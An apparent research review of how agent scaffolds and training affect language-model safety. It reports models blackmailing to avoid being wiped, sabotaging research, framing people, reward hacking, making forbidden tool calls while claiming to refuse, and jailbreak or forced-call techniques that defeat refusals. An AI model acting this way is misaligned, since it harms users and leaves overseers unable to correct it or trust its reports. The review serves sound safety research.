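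A scaffold can make a model better at science without making it more harmful. On a set of hard science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 76% and left its rate of harmful answers unchanged. ChemToolAgent raised both the score, to 68%, and the rate of harmful answers. DrugAgent, the scaffold with the highest rate of harmful answers, cut the score to 28%.

Under deliberate attempts to get around refusals, scaffolds often raised harmful compliance much further, though in some pairings they lowered it.

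Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the scaffolds are responsible, because the instructions, added context, tools and repeated calls all differ between scaffolds. They used GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, for all the judging, and no chemist checked the answers. Judging errors might shift the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 36 of 50 requests, especially as GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 18.7% at the same time.

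### Everyday tasks in five scaffolds

Most people use agents for ordinary errands, where the danger is carelessness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic or checking freight bills. Ninety of the tasks are graded both on correctness and against a written list of criteria that includes safety. For example, an agent might have to leave private details out of a message or avoid recommending that someone pay the same bill twice.

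A first version in November 2026 covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December revision has 19 models and 84,600 attempts. These are the averages for the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Tasks passed | Attempts that failed a safety criterion | The same, without attempts that failed every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 44.7% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Hermes | 43.0% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
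| OpenClaw | 43.0% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| Codex | 42.2% | 16.1% | 15.8% |

The scaffolds differ by at most two points on safety. The difference drops below one point after removing attempts that failed on everything, which probably produced no usable work. The models differ far more, from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

A few pairings of model and scaffold stand out. Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of attempts in Claude Code and 10.3% to 13.4% elsewhere. But 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code failed every criterion, so the higher rate seems to come from the model not working properly in that scaffold rather than from dangerous behaviour. A real effect on safety is more likely for Tencent's Hy4, which failed a safety criterion in 12.0% of attempts in Codex and 18.7% in Hermes, and almost none of these attempts failed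 every criterion.

Many of the failures are mild. On the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion agents failed most often requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an agent can fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. The criteria are not weighted by severity. The grading is also uncertain. When people checked a sample of the judge model's safety decisions, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. Such grading mistakes probably inflate the failure rates and tend to make scaffolds look more alike than they are.

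### Why the results differ so much

Koc and colleagues compared five complete agents but never tested the models without a scaffold. If all five scaffolds reduced a model's caution by the same amount relative to a chat, this comparison would not show it. Chiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used the model alone as a baseline and found large drops in refusals. The finding that scaffolds hardly differ on everyday tasks is therefore compatible with the finding that some scaffolds weaken a model's refusals.

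The scaffolds also have different origins. Claude Code, Codex and the other three in *ShellBench* are general-purpose products under constant maintenance, while the science scaffolds came from research projects with a narrower purpose. Gringras's version of map-reduce withholds part of the question from the model, which there is little reason to do in a general-purpose agent.

How a study defines unsafe behavior matters at least as much. Noticing that a plan omits a child's pickup takes the same attention as getting the plan right, and models did their tasks about equally well on average across the scaffolds in *ShellBench*. Refusing a request for a more toxic compound takes little skill, but the model has to treat the request as one to refuse. A scaffold can interfere with that by rewording the request, moving it to another part of the prompt or surrounding it with instructions to be a productive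 chemist. Nobody has shown that this happened in DrugAgent, but it would explain why a scaffold can sharply reduce refusals while carefulness stays about the same.

The evidence is mixed on which models are most sensitive to a change of scaffold. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that the choice of scaffold matters more for stronger models, because weaker ones cause harm in every scaffold. In *ShellBench*, by contrast, the scores of the top four models varied by less than three points across scaffolds, while those of several weaker models varied by more than six.

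### The missing fact about training

None of these researchers knew which scaffold, if any, the developer had used for safety training when they compared scaffolds. Gringras points out that direct use is itself a setting, and that developers may have tuned their models to behave safely in it. If so, every scaffold is somewhat unfamiliar to the model, and safety scores would be expected to drop. But a scaffold that removes the answer options, or tells a critic to suspect bias everywhere, would change the scores regardless of how the model was trained.

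*ShellBench* allows a rough check because two of its scaffolds come from developers whose models it tests. The three Claude models failed a safety criterion in 15.0% of attempts in Claude Code and 15.1% on average in the other four scaffolds. The five OpenAI models failed one in 12.0% of attempts both in Codex and elsewhere. Adjusted for how other companies' models did in the same scaffolds, the Claude models' failure rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower in Claude Code than elsewhere, and the OpenAI models' rate was about 1.7 points higher in Codex. These results therefore don't show that models are consistently safer in their developer's own scaffold. They are weak evidence about refusals, which *ShellBench* hardly tests, and here too the other scaffolds may not have been new to the models.

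Researchers could test this directly by copying the design that Peng and colleagues used for bug fixing. They would give two copies of a model the same safety training, each in a different scaffold, then measure how often each copy refuses requests in both scaffolds. Outsiders can do this only with open models, where they can also check whether training ties safe behaviour to one setting.

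## Can training make a model safe in one setting and unsafe in another?

It can, at least in experiments. Researchers have trained models that pass ordinary safety tests but give harmful answers when a prompt resembles part of their training data. Many models also refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when they have tools. However, safety training in conversation sometimes carries over to tool use, and in Anthropic's 2026 experiments it carried over very well. Almost all of this research compares chat use to agent use, so it is weaker evidence about switching from one agent scaffold to another.

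A swap could make a model less safe in at least four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training did not cover the new kind of input | A model refuses in chat but makes the harmful tool call | Gap shown in many models, cause partly inferred |
| The new scaffold has no place for a cautious action | A model that learned to ask before a payment has no way to ask | Inferred |
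| The old scaffold supplied the safeguard | The new scaffold lacks the filter that blocked forbidden calls | Shown |
| Good behaviour depends on cues in the prompt | A model misbehaves when it has to answer inside a code template | Shown in small training experiments, inferred for real swaps |

### Refusals that stop at the tool call

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of each request, some for a plain chat and some for a model with tools such as wire transfers and patient records. A program flagged forbidden tool calls, such as a trade order that leaves out the required approval. Five open models each received 384 harmful requests in every version. The last two columns split the tool results by system prompt.

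| | Refused in chat | Forbidden call on those same requests | With a neutral prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made a forbidden call on 150 of those 289 when it had tools. The program wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. But the versions with tools also included instructions on which tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was forbidden.

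Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity just before it answered harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and treated the difference as a refusal signal. With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the forbidden calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. The signal is an imperfect measure of refusal, though, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, when it should have made them refuse less.

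A model may also refuse in words and make the forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 in 17,420 runs, most of which involved requests for protected data. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt told the models to check that a request was authorised, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

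These figures probably overstate how often models contradict themselves. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message a model wrote after its tool calls, and in a third of the runs their software blocked forbidden calls. A model that writes "I cannot" after a block may just be reporting what happened.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoid this problem by counting only refusals that a model wrote in the same turn as the tool call, before it saw any result. They gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page, and a tool to fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, but after these calls the models gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time on average.

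A model that makes fewer tool calls isn't always safer. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from memory.

### Why did Claude 4 blackmail people?

Gupta and colleagues can't say whether the models' safety training left out tools, because they didn't see that training. Anthropic has examined this question for its own models. In 2025, it published tests in which a model works as an agent at a fictional company and has a chance to do something clearly unethical. In the best-known test, the model reads in the company's emails that it is about to be wiped and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

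In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They consider three explanations for the model's unsafe behaviour: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, other training caused it, or the safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about rogue AIs. They think the gaps were largely responsible.

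The evidence that the safety training didn't reach these situations is indirect but fairly good. A smaller version of the training, run on a smaller model, reduced the rate of bad behaviour only slightly, and the rate soon stopped falling. If the training had rewarded the behaviour, the rate should have risen.

### When safety training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of this kind, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

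| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the agent behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the agent explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Chats that advise a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats contained no tools, and the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. Training on these chats worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations that closely resembled the tests. Most of the effect came from the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

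This result suggests that the lack of tools in the safety training only partly explains Claude 4's failure, since more training without tools fixed the problem. The content of the older conversations probably also lacked something, perhaps reasons that apply to a model's actions as well as its answers.

Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues made these changes to RL exercises in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The model's behaviour in the agent tests improved faster than it did with the plain chats alone, by a small but significant margin. Because they made both changes together, it's unclear which helped.

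Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence that it is safe in other settings, because Anthropic had trained it on situations similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. The scores of later models, beginning with Opus 4.5, are better evidence because Anthropic did not train them on situations similar to the test.

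A perfect score on a well-known test doesn't show how a model will behave in situations the test doesn't cover. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and again found agents behaving in concerning ways.

Nawal and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer in seven open models. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of these examples involved tools. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call then fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

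The results for the other four models were unclear. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using it for harmless requests altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens. The researchers trained each model only once with the same settings, so gentler training might have worked better. But in three of the seven models, learning to refuse in words clearly reduced harmful actions.

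Safety measures can also carry over from one set of tools to another, which is closer to a scaffold swap. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) studies attacks that spread a harmful goal over several turns. It set up several defences using 55 tasks with a file system, then tested them with eight other kinds of tools, such as databases, a terminal and online shops. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time against unprotected agents, and 15.9% to 33.6% of the time against agents using a defence called MAGE. The paper's own method did better still in nearly every case. Some of these defences train the model while others give it a store of past experience, so the result doesn't depend on training alone.

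### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Training a model on transcripts from its new scaffold can reduce mismatch loss, but it may also make the model less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful tasks before and after training them on transcripts of harmless web browsing or programming.

| Before → after training | Harmful web tasks completed | Web refusals | Harmful code tasks completed | Code refusals |
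|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | | | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All the models completed more harmful tasks after training, but part of the increase came from greater skill. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more web tasks than before but completed at least twice as many harmful ones, probably because they had become better at using websites. On the code tasks, all five models refused less often, so the training seems to have made them less cautious there.

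The models could still refuse after training. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model to begin each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used a program to search for better opening words. The best ones raised refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on code tasks, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.8%.

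Removing harmful actions from the training data may not be enough to prevent such effects. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on artificial transcripts of tool use, then testing whether it would leak confidential information to serve a goal. The leak rate rose from 4.6% to about 24%, whether or not the researchers had filtered the harmful actions out of the transcripts. Training on transcripts that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%.

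*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agents first learned to handle risky but legitimate requests safely, then had further training to be more helpful. The researchers expected the second stage to undo the first, but 84% of the safety gains survived. One likely reason for the difference is that these agents had learned caution while using tools, whereas Hahm and colleagues relied on whatever safety training the developers had given their models. A developer who adapts a model to a new scaffold might therefore do better to include safety training in that scaffold from the start, though neither study compared the two approaches directly.

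### When the agent has no way to ask

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses RL to reward an agent for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. If that agent is moved to a scaffold that runs unattended overnight, or to one like mini-swe-agent that accepts only shell commands, it can still ask for confirmation, but nobody will answer. The scaffold may also treat the question as an error or as the end of the job.

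If an agent is trained to ask for confirmation and a new scaffold removes the means of asking, its behavior could be safe or unsafe. It might stop, which would reduce performance somewhat but do no harm. Or it might try again in the only form the scaffold accepts, and carry out the action it would otherwise have asked about. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have trained an agent this way, removed the means of asking and measured the result.

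Related evidence makes this plausible. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which forcing older models to make a function call overcame their safety training more than 90% of the time. A model that is forced to make a call can't answer with a refusal. The experiment with "I can't" also shows how much the first words of a response matter, and a scaffold that requires a tool call at the start prevents the model from opening with those words. Both cases concern refusing, though, and an agent that has learned to ask may behave differently.

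### When the old scaffold did the protecting

A model can seem careful because its scaffold stops it from doing damage. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, actions that a system blocks, and actions that take effect.

Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same requests with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With a neutral prompt, the software reduced leaks of personal data by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 points for the other models. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and none was statistically significant, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. If a company moved one of these models to a scaffold without the software,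 the leaks it had prevented would return.

A few sentences in the system prompt can also account for much of a model's safety. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, and in 73% when the prompt told it to check authorisation before calling any tool. Claude went from 80% to 95%, so a scaffold that left out the instruction would reduce its safety less. But Claude's lead came mainly from using tools less. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time with the neutral prompt.

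All of this can happen without a mismatch with training. But training inside a well-protected scaffold could make the problem worse if the model learned to rely on the software to block harmful actions. In one run, Claude recognised a request as an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. The software blocked the calls. This shows that a model can rely on safeguards it has not checked, but nobody knows whether Claude learned to do so in training.

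### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model can also learn to behave differently depending on details of the prompt that seem unrelated to safety. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier finding that GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

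Developers would normally notice a model that praises Nazis and try to correct it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on about 200 harmless examples completely removed the problem in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues checked whether such remedies also work when the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data.

| Model and training | Harmful answers without a cue | With a cue |
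|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

For GPT-4o, the cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions, such as how to make money quickly, were unrelated to code. Coding scaffolds often require answers in a fixed format, so switching to one could accidentally introduce a similar cue.

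Some remedies worked much better than others. Mixing good conversations into the training data hid the problem almost completely but didn't solve it. Training on ten thousand good conversations afterwards removed nearly all of it, though what remained was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a sentence to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its character. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were harmful. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts produced no harmful answers.

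Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it halved the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

These were small supervised training runs on data the researchers had deliberately made harmful. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a more realistic setting. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the models learned during RL to reward hack, meaning that they exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work, and they became misaligned more broadly. After safety training on chat-like prompts, harmful behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agents.

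That is the clearest case so far of safety training that worked in one setting and failed in another, though it again compares chats with agents rather than one scaffold with another. Inoculation during RL, which meant telling the models that reward hacking was allowed, reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. A cheaper version, which rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and then used SFT, failed to prevent the problem, especially in the tests with agents.

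A cue may also matter in a released model. Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in one of their sabotage tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the model misbehaved considerably more often when it wasn't called Claude. They suggest that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. Many scaffolds give their agent its own name, so changing the scaffold could easily change this cue. But this is a single test on an older model, and the model misbehaved quite often even when it was called Claude.

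### Do answers to questions predict what an agent does?

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will act. Such tests assume that a model's answers to short descriptions match its behaviour in a real scaffold, which the paper calls scaffold-generalization.

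In one example, a questionnaire asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself, given that it could and that its company will retire it tomorrow. An agent in the same position would instead see lunch plans in a chat channel, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model version, and a folder of deployment files. Nothing in this material would state that the agent faces a moral choice or present it with two options.

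They identify four differences between the two situations. An agent receives long, messy input, builds its actions out of many small steps, and adapts over time as it sees the results. Its scaffold also changes how it reasons by adding plans and memory. A model's answers would have to hold up across all four differences, yet even small changes in wording often alter what a model says.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give good reason to doubt that a model's answers about how it would act match its behaviour as an agent, but some of their evidence is about ability instead of behaviour. For example, they cite a scaffold that raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds affect performance, but not that a model misreports how it would act. The studies in which models refuse requests in chat but comply as agents are more relevant. They are still inconclusive,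 because refusing a request is different from predicting one's own behaviour. A direct test would compare a model's answers with its behaviour as an agent in the same situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

Anthropic's experiments provide the best evidence that a model's answers about its values can predict its behaviour in a quite different setting. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different amounts and kinds of text about Claude's constitution. They then asked the models open-ended questions about their values and separately ran the blackmail test, which involves long emails and tools. Models that gave better answers also did better in the blackmail test.

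This reply is limited because all of these models came from one developer and had the same general kind of training, which may have improved both their answers and their conduct. A model trained only to give good answers might answer well without behaving well. The result also shows which versions are safer than others, but not how often any of them would misbehave. In addition, the models described Claude's beliefs differently from what they called their own, and even Opus 4.5 still did this. Asking a model questions is therefore probably useful for comparing versions during development, but a poor substitute for testing the agent that people will use.

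Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the same argument about safety training. Standard methods mostly compare two short text answers to a short prompt, so they can't guarantee good behaviour in an agent. Training inside a scaffold would help, but they doubt one scaffold would be enough, because anyone with access to a model can put it into software its developer has never seen.

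## Does training on many scaffolds remove the dependence?

Training on many scaffolds makes a model depend less on any one of them, but no experiment has removed the dependence. Control policies trained on many robot bodies work better on new bodies, and developers of language-model agents now try the same approach with scaffolds. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes large-scale RL in a mixture of scaffolds. In the most systematic experiment, a model trained in 18 scaffolds lost only one point in new combinations of familiar parts but ten points in Claude Code. A study of RL across four scaffolds found almost no gain. None of the main experiments tested whether safe behaviour carries over.

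### Choosing 18 scaffolds out of 243

Bai and colleagues built their 243 scaffolds from five parts with three versions each. They trained on a subset to avoid giving too little training in each scaffold. Following a rule from experimental design, they chose the subset so that, for any two parts, every pair of versions appeared equally often. For example, the tool interface and the workflow form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, such as opaque tool names with a compulsory plan. If each pair appears λ times, the subset contains 9λ scaffolds.

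Nine scaffolds are too few for five parts, because a set with this balance needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11. That is one for the overall average and two for each part, since three versions can differ from their average in two independent ways. The smallest multiple of nine that is at least 11 is 18 = 2 × 3², so λ = 2. Each version of a part then appears in six scaffolds, and two scaffolds combine opaque names with a compulsory plan. One of these has plain tool outputs and keeps only the last three turns in full, while the other wraps outputs in server metadata and keeps the whole history.

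For each task, Bai and colleagues draw one scaffold at random from the 18 and pair it with the one that differs from it in the fewest parts, which in this set is always two. The plainest scaffold's partner, for instance, has the same prompt, outputs and history, but it renames the tools and adds decoys, and it requires a plan with regular progress checks. The model makes eight attempts at the task in one scaffold, then eight in the other at the next training step.

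### New combinations, and a scaffold from outside

Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on general work in a folder of files. They then tested them on other tasks in 18 combinations that the training had left out, and in Claude Code. These are the larger model's results on one benchmark, ClawGym-Bench, with GRPO as the RL method:

| Training scaffolds | Plainest scaffold | Held-out combinations | Claude Code |
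|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 34.8% | 37.6% |
| The plainest one only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| The chosen 18 | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The version trained in one scaffold lost 11.7 points in the held-out combinations, and the version trained in 18 lost 1.0. Varied training therefore reduced the drop by 10.7 points, and it lowered performance in the plainest scaffold by only 0.2 points. It helped much less with Claude Code, where the version trained in one scaffold lost 13.8 points and the other lost 10.0.

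The held-out combinations are a fairly easy test, because training included every version of every part, and each of the 18 test scaffolds differs from some training scaffold in only one or two parts. The test scaffolds differ from the plainest scaffold in 3.3 parts on average, so the version trained on that scaffold faced a much larger change. The result shows that a model can recombine parts it has trained on, as Qwen3-4B did with tool changes. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model trained with interchangeable scaffold parts, similarly claims only better transfer to "compositionally related" scaffolds.

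Claude Code was not built from these parts, so it is a better test of transfer to unfamiliar software. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 18 scaffolds helped there too, with both models and with a second RL method, PPO, which trains another network to predict rewards:

| Gain over training in the plainest scaffold, in points | Held-out combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model, GRPO | 9.8 | 8.7 |
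| 4-billion model, PPO | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 30-billion model, GRPO | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 30-billion model, PPO | 4.9 | 6.3 |

But the plainest scaffold is a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues also trained the smaller model in three other single scaffolds, and all three did better. The best of them averaged 36.1% in Claude Code, compared with 28.6% for the plainest scaffold and 37.2% for training in the 18 scaffolds. Using 18 scaffolds beats that best single scaffold by only 1.1 points in Claude Code, but by 5.1 points in the held-out combinations.

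The best single scaffold has renamed tools, decoy tools, extra metadata, heavy summarising and compulsory planning, so it probably resembles a commercial product more than the plainest scaffold does. Training on one suitably complicated scaffold may give most of the benefit of training on many when the model is used in Claude Code. But complexity alone isn't enough, because the same model scored only 33.4% in Claude Code after training in OpenClaw, a complete product. Developers who can't tell in advance which scaffold will work have a good reason to train on several.

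### Why 18 scaffolds beat all 243

Most of the benefit came from the first few scaffolds. Training in three scaffolds that together include every version of every part raised the smaller model's score on ClawGym-Bench from 37.3% to 48.8% in the held-out combinations, and from 39.0% to 43.8% in Claude Code. Training in the 18 scaffolds raised these scores further, to 52.8% and 45.4%. Training in all 243 did worse than training in the 18, even though the full set includes the scaffolds used in the test.

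The fixed training budget is probably the reason. Each run has 300 steps of 128 attempts, or 38,400 in total, which allows about 2,100 attempts in each of 18 scaffolds but only about 160 in each of 243. Individual versions and pairs of versions appear equally often in both sets, but the smaller set gives the model over 13 times as much practice in each complete scaffold. The model apparently learns little new from the larger set's additional combinations.

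Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The full set might catch up with a larger budget. The two conditions also differ in how much variation the model sees on each task, which is lower in the full set because a task's two scaffolds differ in one part instead of two.

A random choice of 18 scaffolds scored 47.9% and 42.8%, slightly below the three balanced ones. Giving each task four scaffolds instead of two also lowered the scores, to 49.6% and 42.0%. These gaps are a few points, and each score appears to come from one trained model tested three times, so repeating the training could change the order. The evidence that several scaffolds work better than the plainest one is much stronger than the evidence about which scaffolds to use or how many to give each task.

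### Four scaffolds and almost no gain

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on successful transcripts from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, then applied RL to 5,543 recorded episodes from the same four scaffolds. The RL stage added 0.48 or 0.77 points on average on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how they compared rewards. In a fifth, minimal scaffold not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither significant. The test would probably have detected a gain of about one point.

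These gains are much smaller than the 7.13-point gap in average solve rate between OpenHands and Aider, even though most of the tested versions had been trained in both.

The two ways of comparing rewards pose a general problem for training of this kind. Since RL judges each attempt against an average, the developer has to decide which attempts go into it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task in OpenHands, all successful, and four in Aider, all failures:

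| | Average reward | Weight on each OpenHands attempt | Weight on each Aider attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared within each scaffold | 1 in OpenHands, 0 in Aider | 0 | 0 |
| Compared across scaffolds | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |

The divisor is the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is also 0.5. If attempts are compared only within each scaffold, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Comparing them across scaffolds lets the model learn more from the same data, because all eight attempts count. But training then strengthens whatever the model did in OpenHands, including habits that work only there, and weakens whatever it did in Aider, including sensible steps that failed because of the scaffold.

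Le and colleagues measured both effects. When they compared rewards within each scaffold, 55.1% of episodes had a weight of zero, while none did when they compared across scaffolds. But with cross-scaffold comparison, a simple program could guess the scaffold from the weight alone 4.5 points better than with shuffled labels, an advantage it didn't have with within-scaffold comparison. The choice made little difference to performance in the unseen scaffold, where the cross-scaffold method led by 0.16 points over three training runs (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.72). *ClawGym II* (2026), which mixes OpenClaw and Claude Code in training, compares rewards within each scaffold.

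The researchers also compared the agents' mixes of actions. A program labelled each turn as searching, inspecting, editing, testing or another kind of action. They measured the difference between mixes by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical mixes and 1 bit for mixes with nothing in common. The same model's mixes in two different scaffolds differed by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, while its mixes before and after RL in the same scaffold differed by 0.0003 to 0.0029 bits. The smallest difference between scaffolds was about 59 times the largest difference between the models before and after RL.

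The scaffold affected the mix of actions far more than RL did. Some of the scaffold's effect is unavoidable, because the scaffolds offer different tools. This RL training also changed the model very little, which fits the tiny gains in solve rate. Stronger training might have changed the model's actions more.

### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference between the studies is what they compared. Bai and colleagues compared training on many scaffolds with training on one. Le and colleagues had no model trained on a single scaffold, and the model they started RL from had already been trained on transcripts from all four. Their result measures what an extra stage of RL added, so it isn't evidence that training on varied scaffolds is useless.

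Their models also solved very few tasks, 5.6% before any of the training and 6.5% for the best version. Only 183 of the 1,008 training tasks had both a success and a failure among the recorded attempts. The researchers discarded the rest because RL has nothing to compare when every attempt at a task has the same result. Bai and colleagues' models began at 18% and 35% in the held-out combinations on ClawGym-Bench, so they had far more successes to learn from.

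Bai and colleagues' hardest benchmark, JobBench-Easy, is a partial check on this explanation. Scores on it stayed below 20%. In the held-out combinations, training on 18 scaffolds raised them by 0.5 to 3.6 points, a smaller gain than on the other two benchmarks for both models and both RL methods. In Claude Code, however, the gain on JobBench-Easy was 3.7 to 9.0 points, so low scores can hide an improvement but don't always do so.

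The source of the attempts may matter too. Bai and colleagues' models made fresh attempts throughout training, so they could try something new and learn whether it worked, whereas Le and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of old attempts. When Le and colleagues collected new episodes halfway through training, the result in the unseen scaffold changed by an insignificant 0.13 points. But a single refresh is a poor substitute for continuous practice, and their models also had several times less experience in total than Bai and colleagues'.

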